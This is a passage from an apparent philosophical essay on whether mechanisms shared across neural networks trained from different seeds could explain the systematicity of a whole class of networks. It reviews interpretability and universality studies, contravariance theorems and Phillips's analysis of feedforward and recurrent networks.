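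Other evidence comes from models of different sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The heads doing a particular job sometimes changed during training, but the algorithm stayed the same, and models of different sizes tended to use similar algorithms. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, the heads that seem to help with ambiguous words also emerged in similar ways in the two Pythia models it mainly examines, although one is almost 30 times larger than the other. These comparisons test whether a mechanism recurs in models of different sizes, but they don't show how often it recurs when researchers retrain a model of the same size. To measure that, researchers would need several seeds at each size.

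### Single units in GPT-2

Researchers find far less recurrence when they match units one by one. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds and classed only 1% to 5% of units as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the same method to see when universal units appear. They recorded MLP unit activations in five GPT-2 Small models on 5 million tokens, at three points in training.

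For each unit in one model, Nandan and colleagues found the unit in another model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then applied a random rotation to the other model's activity, searched for the best match again, and subtracted the second correlation from the first. If a unit's best match is 0.70 normally and 0.15 after the rotation, its excess correlation is 0.55. The subtraction removes similarity that an arbitrary direction in the layer would show. They called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

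By this standard, 4.7% of the units were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000. The choice of threshold affected the share more than training time did. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of units passed a threshold of 0.4 and only 2.4% passed one of 0.6. "Universal" is also a loose term here, because the researchers compared the networks in pairs and a unit needed a counterpart in only one other network, so it might have no match in a third.

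More than 80% of the universal units were still universal at the next checkpoint. The share was above 90% in the last layers and lower in layers 2 to 5, which resembles the dip that Bali and colleagues found in the middle of their networks. Ablating the universal units changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating the others reportedly changed them very little. This last result needs checking because, taken literally, it means that one could delete about 95% of the units in a model's MLP layers with almost no effect, which is hard to believe. The control group may have been smaller than the text implies.

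The networks could be much more similar than the figure of about 5% indicates, because they can divide the same information differently among their units. Still, the result shows that a description of a circuit in terms of particular units would rarely carry over to a network trained from another seed.

### Vision models and what training adds

A shared feature could come from training, from the networks' architecture or from the method researchers use to find it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these possibilities because it includes untrained networks and random noise. It compares 162 models, all but one of them trained, with many architectures, tasks and training datasets.

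Mahner and colleagues showed every model the same 22,248 photographs of objects, twelve from each of 1,854 categories. They recorded each model's activity just before the output layer and calculated how similar this activity was for each pair of photographs. They then broke the resulting table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. For example, one dimension might give large weights to animals and another to red things.

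To see which dimensions recur, they paired the 50 dimensions of one model one-to-one with the 50 of another and squared the cosine similarity of each pair. A dimension's universality is its average squared similarity over all the other models, after a correction that sets chance agreement to 0. The one-to-one pairing and the correction avoid two of the problems with the stability score for attention heads.

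Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The practical maximum is about 0.84, because that is the typical agreement when the analysis is repeated on a single model. The most universal dimensions reached about 64% of that maximum.

The random noise baseline scored near zero, so the method doesn't find shared dimensions where there are none. Raw pixels also scored near zero, so the shared dimensions are not simply the most obvious similarities between the photographs. Untrained networks scored near zero too, which shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce these dimensions and networks have to learn them.

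Volunteers then looked at the photographs with the largest weights on each of about a thousand dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by a kind of object or a concept. But a dimension's universality was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how much it contributed to a model's overall pattern of similarities. Studying only the dimensions that recur across models would therefore explain the most interpretable part of each network but leave out much of the rest.

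Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Among 64 models trained to classify the same photographs, four types of architecture did not differ significantly in universality. But some of their comparisons involve only nine or twelve models, too few to detect a moderate effect, and others show that training matters a good deal. Across 23 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same pictures but for different tasks, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality. Networks that learned to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. In another comparison, a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106.

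The agreement therefore seems to hold across many architectures, provided that the networks learn about everyday objects from tasks that people find useful. This makes it a finding about a family of training recipes rather than an architecture class, because an architecture class also includes networks trained only on faces. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased towards useful tasks, but suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself. As some support for this, models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (r = 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (r = 0.76).

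All of this concerns what networks represent just before the output, not the steps that produce those representations. A dimension for dogs might recur in every model even if none of them could distinguish a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) compared processes as well as representations in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and computes each new state from its previous state and the new input. The researchers trained thousands of these networks on simple tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the last value of several switches. The networks had different architectures, meaning different rules for updating the state.

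To understand a recurrent network, researchers often look for its fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged. For example, a network with a single unit and the update s → tanh(2s) has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. If the state starts slightly above 0, it moves to 0.96 and stays there, and if it starts slightly below 0, it moves to −0.96. The network can therefore store one on/off value, with the fixed point at 0 as the boundary. If the update is s → tanh(3s) instead, the outer fixed points are at about ±0.995, but there are still two stable states with an unstable one between them.

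Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this kind of agreement on a large scale. Measures that compare the geometry of the networks' states often separated the networks by architecture, but the arrangement of the fixed points and the transitions between them often looked the same across architectures. Someone using only a geometric measure would have concluded that the networks solved the task differently.

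The task probably explains some of this agreement. A network that has to remember the positions of three switches for an unlimited time needs at least eight lasting states, one for each combination, whatever its architecture. But the task doesn't fully determine how a network moves between these states. The study also supports describing mechanisms at a level between geometry and wiring.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

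Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that as networks grow larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, despite differences in architecture, training data and task. They expect this to hold even between language and vision models. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see are only shadows of a deeper reality. Photographs of cats and sentences about cats both come from the same world, so a network that models either one well enough should learn a similar representation of how cats relate to dogs and bridges.

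Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by checking whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. For example, if "cat" is closest to "dog" and "kitten" in a language model, a photograph of a cat should be closest to photographs of dogs and kittens in a vision model. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or reflects real differences.

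Mahner and colleagues summarise several criticisms. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that a network's width and depth can inflate measures of similarity, and that after correcting for this, mainly the local neighbourhoods remain shared. Megan Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025) found that models of different kinds of data seem to align only if the data have enough information in common. A caption that reads "a cat", for example, leaves out most of what is in the photograph. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that networks can behave similarly with very different representations, so even matching outputs wouldn't be good evidence that the representations have converged.

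The results for vision models don't fit the hypothesis well either. Among the 162 models, universality had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.08) or, where the researchers could measure it, with accuracy in classifying photographs (−0.04). This isn't a direct test, because Huh and colleagues measured similarity differently and compared vision with language as well. But if size and performance alone made networks converge, one would expect some sign of it here.

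The distinction between local and global similarity also matters for behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers on photographs the two networks labelled differently and photographs they labelled the same. On the largest collection, measures of overall geometry gave higher similarity scores for the photographs labelled differently, where one would expect lower scores. Only the measure that compares nearest neighbours gave slightly lower scores for them. A high global score is therefore poor evidence that two networks will treat a particular input in the same way.

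Even if the hypothesis were true, it would only describe which things networks represent as similar. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words and describe similar situations, so every network may represent them as similar, including networks that can't identify who loves whom.

### The missing comparison

The most relevant experiment would be to retrain a network many times and determine whether each copy is systematic and which mechanism it uses. It is unclear whether anyone has done this. Recent studies of systematic behaviour come close, but each lacks something important.

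*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes experiments on 1,680 small transformers, each with about a million parameters. The researchers used 120 different training sets, with 14 seeds for each, and tested whether the networks could handle new elements in combination with familiar ones. They report the average and spread of the scores for each training set, which shows how reliably it produces the behaviour. But scores alone can't show whether the 14 networks trained on the same set succeed in the same way.

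*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compares the internal workings of networks trained under two regimes. The networks have to combine two facts. To say where John's wife was born, for example, a network must first identify his wife as Mary. One network had trained for a long time with few examples of such combinations, and the other had trained briefly with many. The researchers decoded the activity in each layer to see which person or thing it represented. Both networks recovered the intermediate answer, here Mary, in their middle layers, and the paper calls them functionally equivalent in how they reason. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't compare many seeds, so it leaves open how often either regime would produce the same mechanism.

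The missing experiment seems feasible. Researchers could train Tang and colleagues' small transformer from 50 seeds, record how many of the copies are systematic, and swap the place numbers of two symbols in each copy. The hard part would be finding the heads that carry the place numbers in each copy. Even with only 14 seeds, if all the networks had the same mechanism, researchers could be 95% confident that the recipe produces it at least 81% of the time.

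## Whether a shared mechanism would explain the class

Suppose someone trained Tang and colleagues' small transformer from 300 seeds and found that every resulting network was systematic and worked by copying place numbers. They could then be 95% confident that the recipe produces this mechanism at least 99% of the time. But they might still not know why the recipe produces systematic networks, because they would also need to explain why all the networks share that mechanism.

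### The argument from universality

The case for saying that a shared mechanism would explain the systematicity of the class has three premises:

1. Every network from the recipe has a certain mechanism, M.
2. Any network with M can handle "Mary loves John" if it can handle "John loves Mary", because it uses the same parts for both.
3. If all members of a class have an ability because they have M, then the fact that they share M explains why the class has the ability.

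Researchers have to compare many networks to support the first premise, and analyze the internal workings of at least one to support the second. Both premises are necessary, since universality would not explain the class's systematicity if the networks shared a complete lookup table.

The step from explaining each member to explaining the class seems reasonable. Suppose ten restaurant guests fall ill after eating oysters from the same bad batch. The oysters explain why all ten are ill, because the same explanation covers each guest. In Garfinkel's example of the teacher who gives only one A, by contrast, each student's grade had its own explanation. The classical explanation of human systematicity, that everyone's thoughts have parts that can be rearranged, has the same form as the oyster explanation, so anyone who rejects the step for networks would have to reject it for people too.

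A critic can object that sharing M is just one more regularity, so we have only replaced the question of why all the networks are systematic with the question of why they all have M. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar complaint about connectionists who postulate that every network with a node for aRb also has one for bRa.

The complaint is weaker against M. With 100 names and one verb, 4,950 pairs of sentences differ only in who loves whom. The postulate treats each pair as a separate fact, whereas M accounts for all of them together. An explanation also doesn't have to explain its own premises. The oysters explain the illness even if nobody knows why all ten guests ordered them.

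Still, M doesn't explain why training always produces it. Someone who wants to know only the mechanism in each systematic mind doesn't need that explanation, but Fodor and Pylyshyn asked how nature produces only systematic minds, and for trained networks a full answer has to include it. Classical theorists have a similar gap, since they don't say why every human brain develops a classical architecture. They can leave this to biology because they take the architecture to be the same in everyone. A network doesn't have M before training, so nobody can take M for granted in the same way.

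### Law and accident

The ten guests might all have eaten oysters because the restaurant served nothing else, or because each happened to choose them from a long menu. The oysters explain the illness either way, but we can conclude that an eleventh guest would also have fallen ill only if there was no other dish. Philosophers commonly use this kind of test to tell a law from an accident, because a law also holds for cases that could have occurred but didn't.

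If it is a law that a recipe produces mechanism M, then a network trained from a seed that nobody tried would also have had M. Researchers can support this claim by sampling, because they can draw seeds at random. Claims about other sizes or other training data are harder to support this way. There is no obvious population of datasets to draw from, so training networks from 300 seeds on the same English text would reveal little about what the same layout would learn from French, or from half as much English.

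The claim would certainly be false for some training data. For example, a network trained only on chess games would not learn to track who loves whom. If a law had to hold for all possible training data, no law could describe a learned mechanism.

James Woodward offers a less demanding standard in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He calls a generalisation invariant if it would still hold under some range of interventions, which can be limited. For example, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance, until the spring deforms. The rule has exceptions, but it explains why stretching the spring twice as far takes twice the force. On Woodward's view, an explanation has to show what would have happened if things had been different.

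Two generalisations about M have to be invariant in this sense. The first is that networks with M are systematic, which researchers test by intervening inside a trained network, as Tang and colleagues did when they exchanged the place numbers of two symbols. The second is that the recipe produces M. Testing this requires changing the recipe and training again.

Besides showing that M is stable, researchers need to find changes that prevent it. If M appeared whatever they changed, they could rely on it but wouldn't know what produced it. In modular addition, shifting the balance between learned and uniform attention replaced the Clock algorithm with the Pizza algorithm, and removing weight decay left networks with memorised answers. These experiments showed that the mechanism depends on both the attention balance and weight decay.

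In the John and Mary example, researchers could remove from the training data every sentence in which somebody loves Mary, retrain from many seeds, and check whether M still forms and works for Mary. They could then do the same for half the names, and for all but ten. At some point M would presumably stop forming. Researchers would learn more about why training produces M by finding that point than by testing another hundred seeds on the original data.

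### Most networks, but not all

Suppose 95 out of 100 networks have M and the other five have unreliable shortcuts. This would not satisfy a strict reading of Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for a law, because a single exception shows that systematicity does not follow from the recipe.

The exceptions might have an identifiable cause. In van der Wal and colleagues' collection, two of the largest networks did badly on tests after their loss had spiked during training. If all five exceptions had such a spike, one could restrict the law to networks whose loss didn't spike. Fodor could hardly have objected to this in principle, since he argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that the laws of sciences such as psychology have exceptions that lower-level events explain. But researchers would need a way to check the added condition without looking for M. Otherwise, the law would only be that the recipe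 produces M unless something prevents it.

If the exceptions have nothing in common except an unlucky seed, only a statistical law is left. A law that the recipe produces M with probability 0.95 would explain why about 95 networks in 100 are systematic, but not why a particular network is. Similarly, the half-life of a radioactive element explains why about half the atoms in a sample have decayed after that time, but not why one atom decayed and its neighbour did not.

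A statistical law could also explain why a large population has no exceptions only if exceptions were extremely rare. If human development produced a punctate mind once in a thousand births, about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people would have one. The rate would have to be about one in 12 billion for there to be an even chance that no such person exists. Researchers would need to train about 35 billion networks without finding an exception to establish, with 95% confidence, that a training recipe's rate is this low. Comparing seeds can therefore never support a law as strict as the one Fodor and McLaughlin have in mind, and researchers would have to derive it from facts about training. Nobody has tested 8 billion people either, so the strict law about human minds is also partly an assumption.

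Classical theories themselves may not provide a strict law. Goodale and Mascarenhas claim only that symbolic systems are systematic by default, since a needlessly complicated grammar can make such a system punctate. They report that dissatisfaction with this answer led Phillips and Wilson (2014) to use category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them, to identify the symbolic theories that must be systematic.

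If classical theorists settle for systematicity by default, a training recipe that nearly always produces M offers something comparable. However, punctate grammars are more complicated, which is a reason to expect few of them. A count of trained networks shows that exceptions are rare without explaining why.

### Where the credit goes

Suppose researchers find M in transformers, recurrent networks and several other kinds of network trained on the same data. M can't be due to anything peculiar to transformers, because the other networks learned it too. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to neural networks in general. They argue that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common. For networks with different architectures, this could be the task, the data or the use of gradient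 descent.

Simon and colleagues describe a case involving diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise from a random image. Models with quite different layouts, including transformers and convolutional networks, produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same noise. Layout clearly matters less here than one might have thought, but it could still matter, since different layouts can share a property responsible for the similarity. Simon and colleagues mention that researchers can partly explain what such models produce by assuming a bias toward local structure in images, whatever the rest of the design.

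The same could be true of systematicity. Recurrent networks and transformers both process every word of a sentence with the same weights, but a network with separate weights for each position does not. If the first two learned M and the third did not, someone who compared only the first two would wrongly attribute M entirely to the data.

Now suppose that only transformers learn M from this data. Then their layout makes the difference, or the learning rule does, if engineers trained the other networks with a different rule. The data might still be necessary. When a mechanism needs both a certain layout and certain data, one can only ask which changes would remove it, not how much of it is due to each, just as one cannot ask how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

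If many layouts learn M from the same data, each layout seems to contribute little. If only transformers learn it, the layout matters, but a transformer trained on other data might still be unsystematic. Neither result would satisfy someone who wants systematicity to follow from the layout alone. Someone who only wants to know the mechanism in each systematic mind doesn't need to settle whether the layout or the data is responsible, because M explains each network's systematicity however it arose.

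On the developmental reading, which includes the learning rule and normal experience, either result could meet the demand if the training data left out many of the variants. Convergence across many layouts would then be the better result for anyone interested in human minds, because an explanation that applies only to transformers would be unlikely to apply to brains.

Attributing a network's systematicity to its training data raises a difficulty when the data are human language. The text comes from people who can say both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, so a network trained on it may pick up a pattern its writers already had. This could explain why the network is systematic, but not why the writers are. Children also learn from systematic speakers, so explaining human systematicity the same way would require a source other than earlier speakers. That source might be the world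 itself, since most things that can be to the left of something can also be to its right. Researchers could test this by training networks on video or simulated scenes instead of text.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give a general reason to expect different systems to converge. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has. They count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore can't have more solutions than B. They call the principle a tautology but think it has useful consequences, and they use it to explain why networks trained to recognise objects in photographs have come to resemble the visual system of primates.

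For example, a network that has to identify who is loved in the four sentences about John and Mary could use a separate unit for each sentence. With 100 names there are 10,000 such sentences, so a network with 500 units could not do this. Any mechanism that handles all 10,000 also handles the original four, but the harder task rules out using one unit per sentence and leaves mechanisms that bind names to roles. Cao and Yamins suggest that their approach works best when networks are only just large enough for the task, because a larger network has room for more solutions.

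Even when fewer solutions are possible, they may still differ. Once the list is gone, one network could copy place numbers and another could compare sentences word by word. Cao and Yamins don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They distinguish four ways evolution might have produced the solution we see. Perhaps only one lineage could ever have reached a solution. Perhaps several distant lineages reached similar ones, as when different animals evolved fins. Perhaps several different solutions were possible but only one happened to arise, or perhaps several arose. In biology it can be hard to tell whether a solution had to arise or just happened to, but with networks, researchers can repeat the training from another seed.

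The BERT copies fit the principle quite well. Many different ways of reading sentences seem to be good enough for ordinary sentence pairs, and a task that also included swapped sentences would have ruled many of these out. But none of the copies had mastered the swap, and the principle covers only what successful networks have in common, not how often training succeeds. Cao and Yamins say that success at a hard task is unlikely without just the right features. A harder task could therefore make successful networks both more alike and rarer. Fodor and Pylyshyn demand a process that produces only systematic minds, so training would have to succeed reliably.

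*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems. It distinguishes two ways in which layers of two networks can match. The match is weak if a linear map plus a constant shift turns the states of one layer into the states of the other. It is strong if the individual units also pair up, so that each unit's input in one network is a multiple of its partner's input in the other. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks match weakly at two adjacent layers, and the task uses all the units in the earlier layer, then the earlier layer also matches strongly.

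This happens because the units are not linear. Suppose one network feeds x and y into two units that set negative inputs to 0, and another feeds the rotated pair (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 into two such units. The first network's units output (0, 0) both when x = −1 and y = −2 and when x = −2 and y = −1. The second network's units output (0, 0.71) in the first case and (0, 0) in the second, so only the second network's next layer can distinguish the two cases. The two next layers can match only if they don't use such differences. If the task requires them to use such differences, the networks can't have started from rotated axes.

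In a further theorem, Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks match weakly at the last layer and neither has redundant units, then in almost all cases their earlier layers match strongly too. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being among them. They also prove versions that tolerate small mismatches, and conclude that similar solutions to sufficiently hard tasks are probably inevitable.

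The conclusion depends heavily on the conditions. Many trained networks seem to have redundant parts. In Tang and colleagues' transformer, for example, other heads partly compensated when the output head failed. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large networks probably use a good share of the units in each layer, since they keep performing better as they grow, but they say researchers still have to measure this. They also leave open whether training favours the exceptional weights for which the theorem fails. They see no reason to think it does, but gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random.

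Requiring the last layers to match is also a stricter condition than requiring both networks to succeed. The clock and the pizza, for example, both choose the right sum but give it different scores, so the theorem doesn't imply that their earlier layers should match. A task that rewards only the right choice can have several solutions that work equally well. Modular addition may be too easy to be a fair test, and Cao and Yamins warn against studying simplified tasks because these may have many dissimilar solutions. But simplified tasks are also the ones researchers understand well enough to tell whether two networks use the same mechanism.

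Yamins and Nayebi report a result by Ann Huang and colleagues (2025) that supports a modest version of the principle. When recurrent networks were trained on harder tasks, their activity changed over time in more similar ways across seeds, but their weights differed more. Harder tasks may therefore make the way a computation unfolds more similar across networks, even when the weights are not.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi's results about individual units carry over to the MLP layers, and they prove a comparable result for attention heads. The residual stream matches only weakly. This is consistent with the idea that its axes are arbitrary, and it would let researchers look for shared mechanisms in the parts that read from the stream and write to it. But none of these theorems is about systematicity. They apply equally well to two networks that answer every question about John and Mary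 in the same wrong way.

### Deriving a fact about the class

About ten years after Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, the cognitive scientist Steven Phillips gave an example of a class-level explanation. In *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, he argues that two widely used kinds of network lack systematicity, whatever their size and however many examples they learn from. He reached this conclusion from how the units connect, what the learning rule does and what the task requires, and used trained networks mainly to check it.

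His networks use local codes, in which each name has its own unit that is on only for that name. He tests whether a network can handle a name in a position where it never appeared during training. In the simplest case, a feedforward network, whose activity passes once from input to output, receives a pair such as (John, Mary) and has to reproduce it. The network has separate input and output units for each position.

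Suppose Mary comes first in some training pairs but never second. The output unit for "Mary in second position" should then be off in every example, so the network never learns when to turn it on. The network does learn to recognise Mary in first position, but it stores this in the weights of a different unit. It can therefore reproduce (Mary, John) but not (John, Mary). Lucky starting weights could make it succeed anyway, but Phillips considers this very unlikely.

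A simple recurrent network reads the two names one at a time through the same units, and outputs them the same way. What it learns about Mary in first position can carry over to second position because the same weights handle both. Phillips trained such networks on five names, one of which never came second. After training on 200 pairs, they handled the missing cases perfectly in all five runs.

The same kind of network failed at a slightly different task, in which it read a pair and then a question asking for either the first or the second name. To see why, consider a hidden unit meant to turn on exactly when the answer is Mary. Let q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> be what the two questions add to its input, let m be what a pair with Mary first adds, and let m′ be what a pair with Mary second adds. The unit turns on when its total input exceeds a threshold θ. When Mary comes first, it should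 turn on for the first question only, so

q<sub>1</sub> + m > θ > q<sub>2</sub> + m, which requires q<sub>1</sub> > q<sub>2</sub>.

When Mary comes second, it should turn on for the second question only, so

q<sub>2</sub> + m′ > θ > q<sub>1</sub> + m′, which requires q<sub>2</sub> > q<sub>1</sub>.

No single hidden unit can satisfy both, so the network needs at least two to detect Mary, one for each position. If Mary never comes second in training, the network gets no information about how to use the second unit. With 20 hidden units, the networks learned all their training examples but never gave the right answer when that answer was the name that had never come second in training.

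Phillips's analysis explains why networks of a certain kind are not systematic, which is nearly the opposite of what Fodor and McLaughlin asked for. It covers seeds that nobody has tried, and it shows that weights for different positions would have to depend on one another, as they do in Smolensky's tensor products. The analysis isn't quite a proof. Algebra shows that one unit is not enough, but the claim that training won't happen to set the second unit correctly rests on an argument about missing information, which the experiments support.

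The result also depends on the local codes. If all names had similar codes, a network might handle "Mary" in a new position because its code resembles the one for "John". Phillips doesn't rule this out, but he insists that anyone who relies on similar codes must explain where they come from. He also points out that the connections alone aren't enough to predict the result, because the same recurrent network passes one test and fails the other.

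### What transformers would need

Transformers avoid the obstacle Phillips found, because they use the same matrices at every position. Suppose the answer to a question comes from a single attention head that attends only to position j. The score of each name n is then

u<sub>n</sub> · W x<sub>j</sub>,

where x<sub>j</sub> is the vector at position j, W combines the matrices through which the head reads and writes, and u<sub>n</sub> is the output vector for n. If x<sub>j</sub> represents only the name, the position no longer matters. A head that has learned to answer "Mary" when she is the lover will then also answer "Mary" when it attends to her as the beloved.

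This shows that the layout makes systematicity possible, but not that training will produce it. The head also has to find the right position for any name, and other parts of the network could instead learn a separate rule for each name and role. BERT, for example, is a transformer, but its copies failed on swapped sentences.

To derive systematicity for transformers, theorists would first need to describe exactly which properties of the training data make binding names to roles worthwhile. Morwani and colleagues could rely on the symmetry of the addition table, which ordinary text lacks. Theorists would then have to show that training favours binding over lists and shortcuts that fit the data equally well, and that gradient descent reaches the binding solution from random weights in a realistic number of steps. Wu and colleagues' network relied on shortcuts for thousands of steps, so a theorem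 about the best possible network would not have predicted its behaviour at that stage.

Simon and colleagues regard most of this as unfinished work. Their open problems include what a theory of natural data would look like, whether networks tend towards simple functions in some precise sense, and how to define a feature mathematically. They are still optimistic about developing a theory that would describe training the way mechanics describes motion, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". They treat universality as one of five signs that such a theory is possible. They argue that if many different networks behave alike, a simple explanation may exist, and theorists know which facts to start with.

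They are more cautious about what the networks share, and they list the choice of similarity measure among the open problems. They also don't settle on one explanation for convergence. It could come from structure in the data. Theorists have proved that it can come from gradient descent itself in networks without nonlinear units. In some simplified networks whose features stay random, it follows from the law of large numbers, much as long runs of coin tosses end up with similar shares of heads.

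Even if the theory succeeds, it may not provide the kind of necessity Fodor and McLaughlin wanted. Simon and colleagues expect it to predict averages and typical behaviour accurately, but to fail for some small or specially constructed networks. They accept that a theory of large language models is a long way off, and expect theories of individual parts to be useful sooner.

### How and why

Someone could conclude that circuits and theories of training answer different questions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as a search for causal and testable explanations at the level of the model. By that standard, Tang and colleagues could succeed completely without showing that a second network works the same way. Similarly, a physiologist can explain how heart valves keep blood flowing in one direction without explaining why people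 have them, which is a question about evolution and development.

Simon and colleagues see the relationship in much the same way. They compare interpretability to biology and their own project to physics, and hope that a theory of training can explain circuits as the theory of evolution explained organs. They think each field needs the other. Interpretability researchers find mechanisms that theorists would not have known to look for, such as the waves in modular addition, which Morwani and colleagues later derived for a simplified network. Theorists can work out when common assumptions about circuits hold, such as the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in a network's activity.

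This division of labour is sound, and it applies to explaining how likely a training recipe is to produce a systematic network. A circuit explains why networks with a certain mechanism are systematic, and a theory of training would explain how often the recipe produces that mechanism.

But Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about the class is harder to divide. Someone could in principle prove, without describing any mechanism, that a recipe produces systematic networks, just as Phillips argued for the opposite conclusion without describing one. The proof would have to cover every network the recipe could produce, including any that reached the right answers in ways nobody has thought of. Knowing the mechanism would make the problem easier, because theorists could then ask whether training leads to one particular way of binding names to roles.
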